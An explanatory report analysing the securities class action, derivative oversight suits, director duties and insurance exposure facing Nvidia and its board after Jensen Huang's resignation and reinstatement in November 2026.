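# Legal and insurance exposure of Nvidia's board after Jensen Huang's reinstatement in November 2026

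## What happened at Nvidia and who can be held liable

Nvidia is an American company that designs the chips behind most of today's artificial intelligence. Jensen Huang co-founded it in 1993 and ran it until November 2026, when he resigned after press reports of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspected of spying for China. Less than two weeks later, the board of directors reinstated him at the urging of President Donald Trump. *Nvidia and Board Still Face Legal Risks After Jensen Huang's Return* (Hals, 2026) lists the legal risks that remain: a shareholder's suit against the directors, a proposed class action by investors, investigations by the securities regulator and the FBI, congressional hearings, and a review by Nvidia's own independent directors. Most of the claims at issue are still allegations, and no court had ruled on any of them by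 early December.

### From the apology to the reinstatement

On Sunday, November 8, Huang apologised to Nvidia's staff in an email, which the company published as *A Message to Our Company*. "I was unfaithful to my wife", he wrote, without naming anyone else involved. He also promised to cooperate with an investigation the board was opening into national security concerns raised in press reports. The directors said in a statement the same day that they had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, and that they had confidence in Huang. On November 10, Nvidia's independent directors (those who hold no executive post at the company) hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to run the investigation.

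The board's confidence lasted three days. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that a listed company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after a major event, shows that the board accepted Huang's resignation on November 11, with immediate effect, and that the company announced it on November 12. News reports give one date or the other for the resignation. Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the board's first chair.

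Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's departure in its announcement. *Nvidia's Huang Ousted by Board in Move That Roils AI Economy* (King, 2026) treated it as a dismissal, but the company has always described it as a voluntary resignation. According to King, the shares fell in response by as much as 14% on November 12 before partly recovering, and at mid-morning they were down 7.5%, a loss of more than $300 billion in market value.

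A campaign for Huang's return began almost at once. Employees circulated a petition, and Elon Musk and Trump spoke up for him, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang* (2026). On November 17, in his first public statement since resigning, Huang said he would be "honored" to come back. Jones replied within hours, at the start of the company's quarterly earnings call, that the board had unanimously accepted the resignation and "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO".

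Jones also gave the reason for Huang's resignation, which the company had left out five days earlier. He said Huang had resigned after the disclosure of "personal behaviour inconsistent with the company's code of conduct standards and cultural norms", according to The Hitavada's *Hours after Huang offers to return, Nvidia chair says no plan* (2026). The board had hired the recruitment firm Heidrick & Struggles to find a permanent successor and set up a committee of directors to oversee national security and export controls.

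The refusal lasted six days. Nvidia's shares had lost a third of their value since November 9, and by Friday, November 20, the S&P 500 was more than 10% below its recent high, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang is back* (2026). Trump lobbied the board over the weekend. On Monday, November 23, Nvidia announced that its directors had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang in all three posts, effective immediately. The company did not say which day they voted. Jones stayed on as chair. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on Monday, then fell again on Tuesday.

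The directors gave two reasons for reinstating Huang. A series of meetings with him had satisfied them about his "candor and ability to lead", and input from senior levels of the US government had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk. On November 17, Jones had said that refusing to reinstate Huang was in the best interests of employees, customers, partners and shareholders. On November 23, he cited the same four groups in favour of reinstating him. Jones did not retract his earlier account that Huang had left because his conduct fell short of company rules. The directors rehired Huang before the independent committee had reported, though the company said the committee would complete its investigation.

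### Alice Huang, Megaspeed and the export rules

The woman in the spying reports is Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to Jensen Huang. She worked in television journalism in China, then in banking and investment management, according to AsiaOne's *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese businesswoman linked to Nvidia CEO* (2026). She then became a senior executive of Megaspeed International, a data centre company in Singapore that bought Nvidia's chips. She has since left Megaspeed, and AFP's *Spies and silicon chips* (2026) describes her as a former director.

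Megaspeed matters because its chips may have gone to China. Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including Nvidia's, on the grounds that they would help China modernise its armed forces, including its weapons programmes, and extend state surveillance. A buyer in Singapore can acquire the chips lawfully, but passing them on to China without an American licence, a practice known as diversion, would breach these restrictions. According to The Straits Times' *Who is Alice Huang, the Chinese exec accused of spying on Nvidia* (2026), US authorities have scrutinised Megaspeed's purchases for this reason, and Singapore has also looked into the company. *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO, Trump Says No Risk to Security* (Ford, Eastland and Bass, 2026) reports that the Department of Justice is now investigating both Alice Huang and Megaspeed for possible chip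 smuggling.

The spying allegation and the smuggling investigation are separate matters, and either could be well founded without the other. The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials suspected Alice Huang of gathering intelligence on Nvidia for Beijing. China has denied the allegation. Reuters could not reach her, so her own account is missing from the public record. The Business Times' *Alleged Chinese spy at centre of Nvidia firestorm is in Beijing* (2026) cites one source who said she was living in Beijing with the knowledge of security officials. A single source's account is weak evidence. The public case that she was a spy is based on press accounts of what officials suspect.

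Jensen Huang has admitted less than some coverage suggests. King wrote that he had admitted a romantic relationship with Alice Huang, and the Associated Press reported that he had acknowledged an affair with the suspected spy. In his email of November 8, he admitted infidelity but named no one. Hals reported more carefully on November 24 that Huang had acknowledged being unfaithful but had not publicly addressed the individual relationships in any detail. The exact wording could matter in court, where a plaintiff can use a defendant's own statement as evidence but can seldom prove much with a newspaper's paraphrase.

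Huang also reportedly had relationships with Nvidia employees, at least two of them by Hals's count. In early December, Nvidia told the SEC that it could not file its quarterly report on time. Its *Notification of Late Filing* (2026) refers to "violations" of company policy by Huang in connection with relationships with employees, and to a violation by Ajay Puri, a former executive vice president, over a relationship with a former sales leader at Super Micro Computer, another technology company. Nvidia said senior managers had failed to report their relationships as its rules required. It listed this failure among several "material weaknesses", meaning flaws in its financial controls serious enough that a significant error in the accounts could go undetected.

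No judge has tested that statement, but Nvidia would find it hard to disown because the company made it in a filing with its regulator. The company conceded much less about Alice Huang. Investigators are still examining whether Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive broke any law or policy, and whether anyone violated the export rules.

### What directors owe the company, and who can sue them

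Nvidia is headquartered in California but incorporated in Delaware, and the law of the state of incorporation governs what directors owe a company, even if a shareholder sues them in federal court. The two main duties under Delaware law are care and loyalty. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide, and only gross negligence breaches it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith and put the company's interests ahead of their own. Courts start from the business judgment rule, a presumption in the directors' favour. If directors decided in good faith, on adequate information and without a conflict of interest, a judge will not second-guess the decision, even if it turned out badly.

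The duty of loyalty is directors' main source of personal liability. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for breaching the duty of care, and most large companies have such a provision, but no charter can excuse disloyalty or bad faith. A shareholder seeking damages from directors personally therefore has to prove something worse than carelessness. In a suit filed on November 11, an investor alleges that Nvidia's directors made no good-faith effort to oversee the business and Huang, and that they let the company keep giving assurances about Megaspeed until the allegations became public. This is known as a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware case. If the investor proves that the directors failed to make a good-faith effort at oversight, Delaware courts treat that failure as a breach of loyalty.

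That investor brought a derivative suit, in which a shareholder pursues the company's own claim because a board is unlikely to sue itself. Normally the shareholder must first ask the board to bring the case, or else persuade the court that the directors could not have considered the request impartially.

In a securities class action, by contrast, an investor sues on behalf of everyone who bought the stock during a given period and argues that false statements inflated its price. The investor must also show scienter, an intent to deceive or a high degree of recklessness. Lawyers call the case against Nvidia a "proposed" class action because a judge has not yet decided whether one investor may represent all the others.

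If the class action settled, Nvidia and its insurers would pay people who had bought the shares. If the derivative suit settled, Nvidia would receive the money, more probably from the directors' insurers than from the directors themselves.

Nvidia can protect its directors and officers more fully in a class action than in a derivative suit. A company's payment of their legal costs and liabilities is called indemnification. In a class action, Delaware law allows Nvidia to cover an individual's legal fees, settlement and judgment if he or she acted in good faith. In a derivative suit, it allows Nvidia to cover only legal expenses, because any damages are owed to Nvidia itself. Otherwise a director who owed Nvidia $100 million could pay the debt with Nvidia's own money, and the suit would achieve nothing.

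Directors' and officers' (D&O) liability insurance pays certain defence costs, settlements and judgments in claims over how a company was run. A standard policy has three parts. Side A pays individuals whom the company cannot indemnify, Side B repays the company for indemnifying them, and Side C covers the company's own liability in securities cases.

Officers such as Kress or a head of sales owe Nvidia the same duties of care and loyalty as directors do, but they have less protection from damages. Since 2022 Delaware has let companies excuse officers from damages for carelessness, as it already did for directors, but the officers' protection doesn't cover derivative suits, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. An officer can therefore owe the company money for gross negligence where a director would owe nothing. Holding a senior post at Nvidia is not itself evidence of wrongdoing.

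| Possible defendant | Kind of claim | Stage in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Securities class action over what the company told investors | Proposed |
| | Penalties, if government investigators establish violations | Investigations open |
| Jensen Huang | Securities class action over statements to investors | Proposed |
| | Derivative claim for breach of his duties as officer and director | Possible |
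| The directors | Derivative suit for bad-faith failure to oversee the company (Caremark claim) | Filed November 11 |
| Other officers | Derivative claim for breach of duty, or a securities claim against anyone who knowingly or recklessly misled investors | Possible |

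## The investor class action against Nvidia and Huang

Mark Kistenmacher, a retail investor, sued Nvidia and Jensen Huang on Monday, November 9, the day after Huang's apology to staff. Stempel (2026), in *Nvidia, CEO Huang Sued Over Disclosures Related to Suspected Chinese Spy*, reports that the suit reached the court five minutes after the US stock market closed, with Nvidia's shares down 4.3%. (A reprint misprints the date as October 9.) The case is in the federal court for the Northern District of California, but reports differ on whether it is in San Jose or San Francisco. The case number has San Jose's prefix, while the judge, Charles Breyer, sits in San Francisco.

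The only defendants are the company and Huang; the other directors face the separate derivative suit. Kistenmacher accuses the two defendants of breaking Rule 10b-5, the SEC rule against false or misleading statements in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. He also relies on Section 20(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which can make a person who controls a company liable alongside it. Huang could therefore owe damages for statements that Nvidia's spokespeople made.

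Kistenmacher first proposed to represent everyone who bought Nvidia securities between October 9, 2025 and November 8, 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Investor sues Nvidia over Huang's ties to suspected spy after 4.27% drop*). He amended the complaint on November 13. The class period now runs from December 19, 2024 to November 12, 2026 (Levine, 2026, *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)*), which adds almost ten months of earlier buyers and includes the day Nvidia announced Huang's resignation.

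Kistenmacher may not stay in charge of the suit. Federal law gives other investors 60 days from the first public notice of the suit, until January 8, 2027, to ask the judge to make them lead plaintiff. The judge presumes that the applicant with the largest financial stake should lead, which usually favours a pension fund or an asset manager over an individual. The lead plaintiff normally files a new complaint, and the defendants then ask the judge to dismiss it. The current allegations, which Kistenmacher drew largely from press reports, are therefore likely to change before any judge rules on them.

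To win, investors must prove a material misstatement or omission, scienter, a connection with the purchase or sale of shares, reliance, economic loss, and loss causation (that the deception caused the loss). Judge Haywood Gilliam listed these elements in March 2026 in an older investor suit against Nvidia, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude and Granting Motion for Class Certification* (2026). The connection with share purchases is rarely disputed when a listed company talks publicly about its business, but Nvidia and Huang can contest all the other elements.

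### Whether Nvidia said anything false

Kistenmacher challenges two main assurances. On October 9, 2025, Nvidia said there was "no evidence of diversion" of its chips through Megaspeed, according to Hagens Berman's *NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA) Securities Class Action* (2026), a page by a law firm seeking Nvidia investors as clients. Nvidia also told reporters that Huang's dealings with Megaspeed were normal, though Levine attributes that description to the company and EconoTimes' *Nvidia Faces Investor Lawsuit Over Jensen Huang Disclosure Claims* (2026) to Huang. Kistenmacher says both assurances were misleading because Nvidia left out Huang's relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He says Nvidia also failed to disclose Huang's relationships with employees who reported to him.

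Nvidia had no general duty to disclose an affair by its chief executive. In Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements. Under that provision, investors must identify a half-truth, meaning a statement Nvidia made that was misleading because it omitted the fact.

The word "normal" is a good candidate for a misleading statement. Few people who heard that a chief executive's dealings with a customer were normal would have guessed that he was in a romantic relationship with one of the customer's executives. Nvidia will probably answer that the word described business matters such as orders, prices and meetings. No one has shown publicly that Megaspeed got better terms than other buyers. Much may depend on the exact sentence and the question that prompted it, because an assurance about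 Huang's own dealings covers more than an assurance about Nvidia's sales.

The statement about diversion is hard to attack because it describes only what Nvidia had found. The company had said that its compliance team reviewed Megaspeed's activities and discovered nothing illegal (Dino, 2026, *Nvidia, CEO face shareholder class action over alleged investor deception*). To prove the statement false, investors would have to show that Nvidia held evidence of diversion at the time. So far nobody has publicly established that Megaspeed diverted any chips. Kistenmacher's own complaint quotes a report that the Singapore authorities found insufficient evidence of an offence by the Megaspeed executive.

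A government timeline gives investors a stronger argument. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Investors Have Jan. 8 Deadline to Seek Lead-Plaintiff Role* (2026), the Departments of Commerce and Justice said in a joint statement that Commerce opened its Megaspeed inquiry in 2024 and sought Nvidia's records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, so it had already blocked sales to Megaspeed when it gave its assurance that October. Investors can argue that omitting this fact made "no evidence of diversion" a half-truth. Nvidia can reply that a careful supplier stops selling when officials start asking questions, and that suspicion isn't evidence. Still, most shareholders would have wanted to know about the list, which doesn't concern anyone's private life.

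### When a chief executive's relationship becomes material

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information about the company. An executive's affair seldom meets that standard on its own, and courts have been reluctant to treat breaches of an ethics code as securities fraud.

The closest precedent comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Judge Breyer. Mark Hurd resigned as chief executive of Hewlett-Packard in 2010 after the company investigated his relationship with a contractor and concluded that he had broken its standards of business conduct. Investors sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting its ethics code while Hurd was violating it. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the suit, reasoning that an ethics code expresses how a company hopes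 its people will act and does not promise that they are acting that way.

Investors in the broadcaster CBS had slightly more success. In 2020 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of their suit over sexual misconduct allegations against the chief executive, Leslie Moonves, but let one claim proceed. It concerned a public remark in which Moonves spoke as though he was only then learning how widespread such misconduct was. The investors alleged that he already knew of an accusation against himself. The ruling does not bind a court in California, but the two cases are consistent in requiring investors to identify a specific statement that the private conduct contradicted.

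On that reading, investors have a weak claim over Huang's reported relationships with employees if they can cite only Nvidia's code of conduct. They might also cite the unreported relationships that Nvidia listed in December as a material weakness. But "material" there refers to the accuracy of the accounts, not to what would influence someone buying shares.

The relationship with Alice Huang is more clearly connected to the business. Megaspeed had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Hagens Berman, and US officials were examining whether it had helped China get restricted chips. A shareholder who knew that the chief executive was involved with a senior figure at Megaspeed would have had reason to discount Nvidia's assurances about that company. The relationship probably became material only once that scrutiny began or once it seriously threatened Jensen Huang's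 job.

The threat to Huang's job may be the more important of the two. If his return could lift Nvidia's shares by 31.5% in a day, buyers would have wanted to know about a secret likely to remove him. The difficulty for the plaintiffs is that accounts of the complaint mention no earlier statement in which Nvidia promised that Huang would stay.

### What Huang knew

Many securities suits fail at the start because investors can't adequately allege scienter, meaning deliberate or reckless deception. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 requires them to set out facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter, one at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. The act also normally bars them from demanding the company's internal documents until the judge has ruled on the motion to dismiss, so they have to build the case from leaks, former employees and public records.

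AsiaOne's *Ex-Nvidia CEO misled top lawyer on affair with Chinese businesswoman, sources say* (2026), a reprint of a mid-November Reuters report, says that Huang misled several of Nvidia's leaders about the nature of his relationship with Alice Huang, including Tim Teter, the general counsel, and Alison Wagonfeld, the chief marketing officer. Press queries raised the subject with the leaders twice, in the autumn of 2025 and in October 2026, and both times Huang described the interactions as appropriate. In two messages in October 2026, he told them that the contacts reflected standard business dealings with customers. He also discussed legal action against The New York Times over an October 2025 article about his public meetings with Alice Huang, but neither he nor Nvidia sued.

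The Reuters report relies on two anonymous people and on correspondence that Reuters read but agreed not to quote. Reuters saw only the messages from October 2026, so its account of 2025, when Nvidia made its statement about diversion, relies on the two people. The Information's *Sex, Lies and AI Chips* is consistent with the report. It says that after the relationship became public on Friday, November 6, Teter went to Huang's home to ask him whether a news report about it was true.

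The messages could weaken Huang's innocent explanation, that he thought the relationship irrelevant to the company and so never considered mentioning it. To tell his general counsel that the contacts were standard business, he must have considered whether the relationship mattered to the company. Legal experts told Reuters that evidence of Huang lying to investors could strengthen the class action, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia's Insurance Protects Board But Not Company Coffers From Litigation* (2026). But misleading a colleague is not fraud on investors, who would still need a public statement that Huang made or approved.

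The plaintiffs would also need to show when the relationship became intimate. Reuters could not establish this, although photographs show the two together as early as December 2023. If it became intimate only after October 2025, the assurances Nvidia gave that month did not conceal an affair.

Nvidia might argue that Huang deceived it too, since the people who drafted its statements believed him. But in a 2015 case about ChinaCast Education, the Ninth Circuit attributed a chief executive's fraud to his company even though he was looting it, because outside investors had trusted him to speak for it. If Huang had scienter, Nvidia probably did too.

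None of this proves that Huang knew of any diversion or espionage. He said in a Bloomberg interview published on October 29 that the US government had not told him of its suspicions about Alice Huang. Hals (2026) noted in *Could Huang, Nvidia and Company's Board Be Held Liable Over Affair Scandal?* that no one has accused him of a crime. The evidence of scienter is much stronger on the relationship than on the chips.

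### Reliance and the cause of the fall

Nvidia's shareholders don't have to prove that they read what the company told reporters about Megaspeed, and few of them will have. In 1988 the Supreme Court adopted a presumption that the price of a widely traded share reflects all important public statements, so anyone who buys at the market price has in effect relied on them. To use the presumption, investors must show that the statements were public, that the shares traded in an efficient market, and that they bought after the statements and before the truth came out. Defendants can rebut it by proving that the statements had no effect on the price.

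Nvidia made that argument in the older case, pointing out that the price had not risen when Huang made the disputed remarks, and lost. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that a false statement can also keep a price from falling. Investors usually demonstrate this effect by showing how far the shares dropped once the truth emerged. Nvidia may have a better argument this time, because a vague word like "normal" is a poor match for detailed news of an affair with a suspected spy, and since 2021 the Supreme Court has told judges to consider such mismatches. No one has yet corrected the more precise statement about diversion, because no one has shown that diversion took place.

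The same problem affects loss causation. Kistenmacher points to three falls in the closing price:

| Date (2026) | Fall per share | Closing price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 9 | $7.97 (4.27%) | $178.67 |
| November 10 | $9.78 (5.47%) | $168.89 |
| November 12 | $7.54 (4.34%) | $166.19 |

Nvidia's shares fell on November 9 after the board announced an investigation and Huang sent an email about his infidelity. The Ninth Circuit held in 2014 that news of an investigation does not by itself reveal a fraud, since investors learn only that there might be one. In 2016 it accepted such news as a partial revelation because a later announcement had confirmed investors' fears. A critical report by Nvidia's independent committee could provide similar confirmation here.

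Reports also differ on when the market learned about the relationship. Kistenmacher starts with news stories from November 6, but Stempel and Hals both wrote that The New York Times had reported it in October. If they are right, Nvidia can argue that its share price already reflected much of the news before the drops Kistenmacher wants to count.

Nvidia's stock fell on November 12, when Huang resigned, and the fall may simply reflect the loss of a valued chief executive. Nvidia will probably cite the stock's jump on his return as proof. The plaintiffs can respond that the concealed risk was that Huang could lose his job over his conduct, and that this risk came true on November 12. The Ninth Circuit requires only that the concealed facts be a direct enough cause of the loss, so the plaintiffs can make this argument. It would be easier to make if Nvidia had said something specific about Huang's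 conduct.

### From a $1 trillion fall to a sum in damages

Claims Journal put the drop in Nvidia's stock during the class period at 20%, or around $1 trillion in market value. AsiaOne gave more than 30% and $1.8 trillion, measured from the record close on October 6. The three declines cited in the complaint total $25.29 a share, or about $600 billion at the share count that Stempel's figures imply. None of these figures is the amount investors could recover.

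Much of the loss fell on people with no claim. Someone who bought Nvidia shares in 2020 and still holds them lost money in November, but the disputed statements had not inflated the price they paid. Someone who bought and sold before the truth came out paid an inflated price but also sold at one. Courts generally measure damages as the inflation in the share price at purchase minus any inflation left at sale. Experts estimate that inflation with an event study, which statistically compares the share's movement on a given day with the movement expected from the wider market, and then try to remove the effect of unrelated news.

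The 1995 statute also caps damages. An investor who keeps the shares cannot recover more than the purchase price minus the average closing price over the 90 days that begin when the correcting information reaches the market. Congress wanted to keep investors from recovering losses caused by a panic if the price soon rebounded.

Suppose an investor pays $200 for a share that would have cost $170 if the truth had been public. The truth emerges and the price drops by $30. The investor's basic claim is $30, but the cap depends on what the share does next:

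| What the share does over the 90 days | Average close | Cap | Most the investor can recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drifts a little lower | $165 | $35 | $30 |
| Stays at $170 for a third of the trading days, then trades at $197 | $188 | $12 | $12 |
| Rallies well past the purchase price | $205 | $0 | $0 |

For an investor who sells during the 90 days, the average runs only through the day of the sale. If this investor sold at $170 just before the rally in the second row, the average would be $170 and the claim would stay at $30. A rally after Huang's reinstatement can therefore reduce the claims of investors who held their shares through it, but not of those who sold before it.

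The start date of the 90-day averaging period is open to argument because the news came out in stages. It ends on February 9, 2027 if counted from November 12, the last day of the class period, or on February 6 if counted from November 9. In early December, more than two months of it remained.

The rebound has probably saved Nvidia little so far. An investor who bought at the November 6 close of $186.64 could claim $25.29 a share if the judge counted all three falls in full. The cap would reduce that claim only if the 90-day average price rose above about $161. By November 20 the shares had lost a third of their value, which puts them near $120. They jumped back to around $160 on November 23, then fell again the next day. A strong recovery through January would lower the claim.

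The cap limits recovery more for the investors whom Kistenmacher added by starting the class period earlier. Nvidia's shares closed at about $131 on December 19, 2024. An investor who paid that price and still holds the shares recovers nothing unless the average drops below $131, however misleading Nvidia's statements were.

### The cryptocurrency case

Nvidia and Huang have just agreed to settle a similar suit. Investors filed it in December 2018, alleging that the two had hidden how much gaming chip sales depended on cryptocurrency miners. Huang had told analysts that a specialised product served most of that demand, but the investors claimed that almost two-thirds of Nvidia's cryptocurrency revenue came from its ordinary gaming chips. When mining collapsed in 2018, Nvidia cut its forecasts, and its shares fell 28.5% over two trading days that November.

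*In re NVIDIA Corporation Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' law firm, BLB&G, gives a history of the case that shows how long such a suit can take. Judge Gilliam dismissed the suit in March 2020 and again in March 2021, the second time because the investors had not adequately alleged scienter. The Ninth Circuit revived it in August 2023 against Nvidia and Huang, but not against Colette Kress or another executive. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Nvidia's appeal and heard arguments, but dismissed the appeal in December 2024 without deciding the legal question, which let the Ninth Circuit's ruling stand. Judge Gilliam certified the class on March 25, 2026.

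On November 24, 2026, the day after Nvidia announced Huang's reinstatement, the investors asked the court to approve a $290 million settlement. The timing was a coincidence, because both sides had accepted that figure from a mediator on September 24, weeks before the scandal. The amount is therefore not evidence about the new case. Nvidia denies wrongdoing, and the court will hold a hearing on preliminary approval on February 4, 2027, according to Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Agrees to Pay $290 Million to Settle 2018 Lawsuit*. Nvidia said its insurers would fund most of the payment. If Nvidia has to pay in the Kistenmacher case, its insurers won't fund the payment, because it now has no cover for its own liability to investors.

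The investors in the earlier cryptocurrency case spent years arguing over what Huang knew. They relied on former employees who described his access to sales data, and on an outside estimate of how much miners had bought. Knowledge is easier for Kistenmacher to prove, since Huang necessarily knew about his own relationships. But Kistenmacher has a harder time connecting the word "normal" to a fall in the share price. The cryptocurrency investors could compare Huang's remarks about revenue with actual figures, and Nvidia itself blamed the missed forecasts on the collapse in mining demand.

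Nvidia had about 600 million shares in 2018, and the two-day fall from about $202 to $145 a share erased some $34 billion in market value. The $290 million settlement was less than 1% of that. At the same percentage, a settlement would be roughly $5 billion for the three falls in Kistenmacher's complaint and more than $8 billion for the $1 trillion figure. Both are probably far too high as forecasts. Claims Journal points out that settlements are a smaller share of larger losses, and the cryptocurrency investors had already survived the motion to dismiss and won class certification.

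The largest securities class action settlement on record is the $7.2 billion one that investors in the energy trader Enron reached with several banks and other defendants in 2006. Unlike Enron, which had falsified its accounts and gone bankrupt, Nvidia is solvent, and nobody in the Kistenmacher case alleges that it invented its profits. Joel Fleming, a lawyer who represents shareholders, said in comments published by Claims Journal that Huang's personal exposure is in theory enormous because Nvidia's market value fell so much. But he expected investors to pursue the company's money first.

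## The lawsuits against the directors for failing to oversee Huang

Two Nvidia shareholders filed derivative suits over the affair on November 11 and 18, 2026, in the same federal court as Kistenmacher's class action. News reports up to early December mentioned no such suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the business court that decides most disputes about directors' duties. One may still be filed there, because well-prepared shareholders usually request the board's records before suing.

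A shareholder sued Huang and the other directors on November 11. The complaint opens by alleging that the US government treats Nvidia's best chips "as national-security assets", according to *Nvidia, Geopolitics, Export Controls, and D&O Risk* (LaCroix, 2026). The shareholder also accuses directors and executives of earning $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags about Huang's affair, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair*.

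Delaware law lets a company recover an insider's profits from trading on its confidential information. A sale alone proves little, because executives at a company whose stock has risen as much as Nvidia's sell regularly, often under plans they adopt months ahead. The shareholder has to show that each seller held important confidential information and traded because of it. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the case, because a director who never asked about Alice Huang could not have traded on what asking would have revealed. The allegation is more plausible against Jensen Huang, or against anyone who knew that the Commerce Department was asking about Megaspeed and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it.

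On November 18, Steve Schnipper filed Schnipper v. Huang (case 3:26-cv-14131) against Huang, Colette Kress and a group of current and former directors. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Shareholder Sues Jensen Huang and Other Officers and Directors* (2026) lists his claims, including breach of duty, waste of company assets and unjust enrichment. He also relies on section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act, which prohibits misleading proxy statements, the documents a company sends shareholders before they vote.

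Section 14(a) attracts plaintiffs because many courts require them to show only carelessness, whereas Rule 10b-5 requires scienter. But Schnipper must point to a misleading passage in a proxy statement and show that the shareholder vote led to Nvidia's loss. That link is difficult to show when shareholders were mostly re-electing directors. In 2021 a federal judge in Delaware dismissed similar claims against another chipmaker's directors because the shareholders had not adequately alleged that its proxy statements were misleading, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2021).

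Schnipper also seeks contribution, which would make individual defendants repay Nvidia part of whatever it loses in the class action. He drew on the pleadings in that case and challenges Nvidia's filings over about the same period that Kistenmacher first chose, October 9, 2025 to November 8, 2026, so the two complaints are not independent evidence. He also cites Huang's pay, which was $32 million for fiscal 2025 and $36 million for fiscal 2026. Fiscal 2025 ended in January 2025, more than eight months before the statements he challenges.

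### Why Caremark claims usually fail

William Allen, the judge who set out the doctrine in the 1996 Caremark case, called it "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted it in 2006 and recognised two forms. A shareholder can argue that the directors made no effort to set up a way for news of a central risk to reach them (a no-system claim), or that they received warnings and knowingly did nothing (an ignored-warnings claim).

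Both forms of oversight claim require bad faith, so directors are not liable merely for setting up a mediocre system, misreading a warning or acting too slowly. A California appeals court, applying Delaware law, upheld the dismissal of a derivative suit against Intel's directors that was brought after the company learned of two defects in its chips that hackers could exploit. According to the law firm Severson & Werson's summary of the ruling, the shareholders had alleged at best that three directors were too slow to see how serious the threat was, and the board already had a procedure for reporting financial risks.

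Shareholders bringing oversight suits had rarely got past a motion to dismiss until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court decided Marchand v. Barnhill, which concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell Creameries. Listeria in Blue Bell's products had killed three people, and the company had to recall everything it sold. Its board had no food safety committee, did not regularly discuss food safety and did not require managers to report contamination. Managers had known of bad test results for years, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed federal food rules and that inspectors visited its plants. The court replied that complying with the rules was management's job, and that the directors still had to try to monitor food safety themselves because it was the risk most likely to destroy the company.

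Boeing's directors lost a similar motion in 2021, over two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. The judge let a no-system claim proceed because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. She also let an ignored-warnings claim proceed because the board had treated the first crash, in October 2018, largely as a public relations problem until the second, in March 2019. The parties settled for $237.5 million. Neither the Blue Bell nor the Boeing case went to trial, and no court found either board liable.

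A case about Walmart may be a closer comparison, because it also concerned lawful products that reached the wrong people. Drug regulators call this diversion, the same word used for what the US government suspects Megaspeed of doing with chips. Shareholders said Walmart's leaders had ignored signs that its pharmacies were breaking the rules on opioids. In April 2023 the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss Caremark claims against the company's directors and officers, according to *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart's Officers and Directors* (Weinstein, Richter and Epstein, 2023).

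### The warnings about Megaspeed

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, and his colleague Tian (2026) made the fullest public case against the board in *Nvidia board's idolatry of Jensen Huang could open the door*, published on November 11, before Nvidia announced Huang's resignation. Neither is a natural opponent of Huang, who has attended their forums for chief executives and contributed to Sonnenfeld's forthcoming book. They argue that directors missed a series of public warnings about Megaspeed, left the matter to management and accepted Huang's word that the dealings were normal.

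The earliest of these warnings came on October 9, 2025, when the New York Times reported that Megaspeed, then little known, had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and was suspected of helping China get round the export rules. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, replied that the compliance team had looked into Megaspeed and found that its owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. He said Nvidia had visited Megaspeed's data centres several times and "found no evidence of diversion". Schnipper points out, however, that a Commerce Department official who visited a Megaspeed data centre in 2024 found it "suspicious".

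On May 13, 2026, Culper Research published a report alleging "uncomfortably close ties" between Jensen Huang and Alice Huang. Culper is a short seller, which profits when a company's shares fall, so the directors had a reason to distrust it. But they could have checked the allegation by asking their chief executive. The subtitle of Sonnenfeld and Tian's article, "If they never asked him, that is the Caremark problem," makes this the centre of their argument.

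That goes further than the law. Failing to ask a question is a breach only if the director knew there was a duty to ask and chose not to. Asking might not have helped anyway, because Huang reportedly misled his own general counsel about the relationship. Sonnenfeld and Tian also write that a board cannot simply trust management, even on risks that nobody foresaw. That is sensible advice, but Delaware judges do not hold directors liable for failing to foresee something.

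A newspaper article or a short seller's report is also weak evidence because the shareholders must show that the directors knew about it, and judges want specific facts, such as a mention in the minutes. The shareholders have such a fact for one director, Brooke Seawell, the chair of Nvidia's audit committee. On June 1, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Seawell and Nvidia's general counsel. In the letter, posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), Warren cited both the Times article and the Culper report. She asked whether the audit committee had commissioned any independent evaluation of Nvidia's export compliance, and what records it had seen to support the claim that there was no evidence of diversion. She requested answers by June 18.

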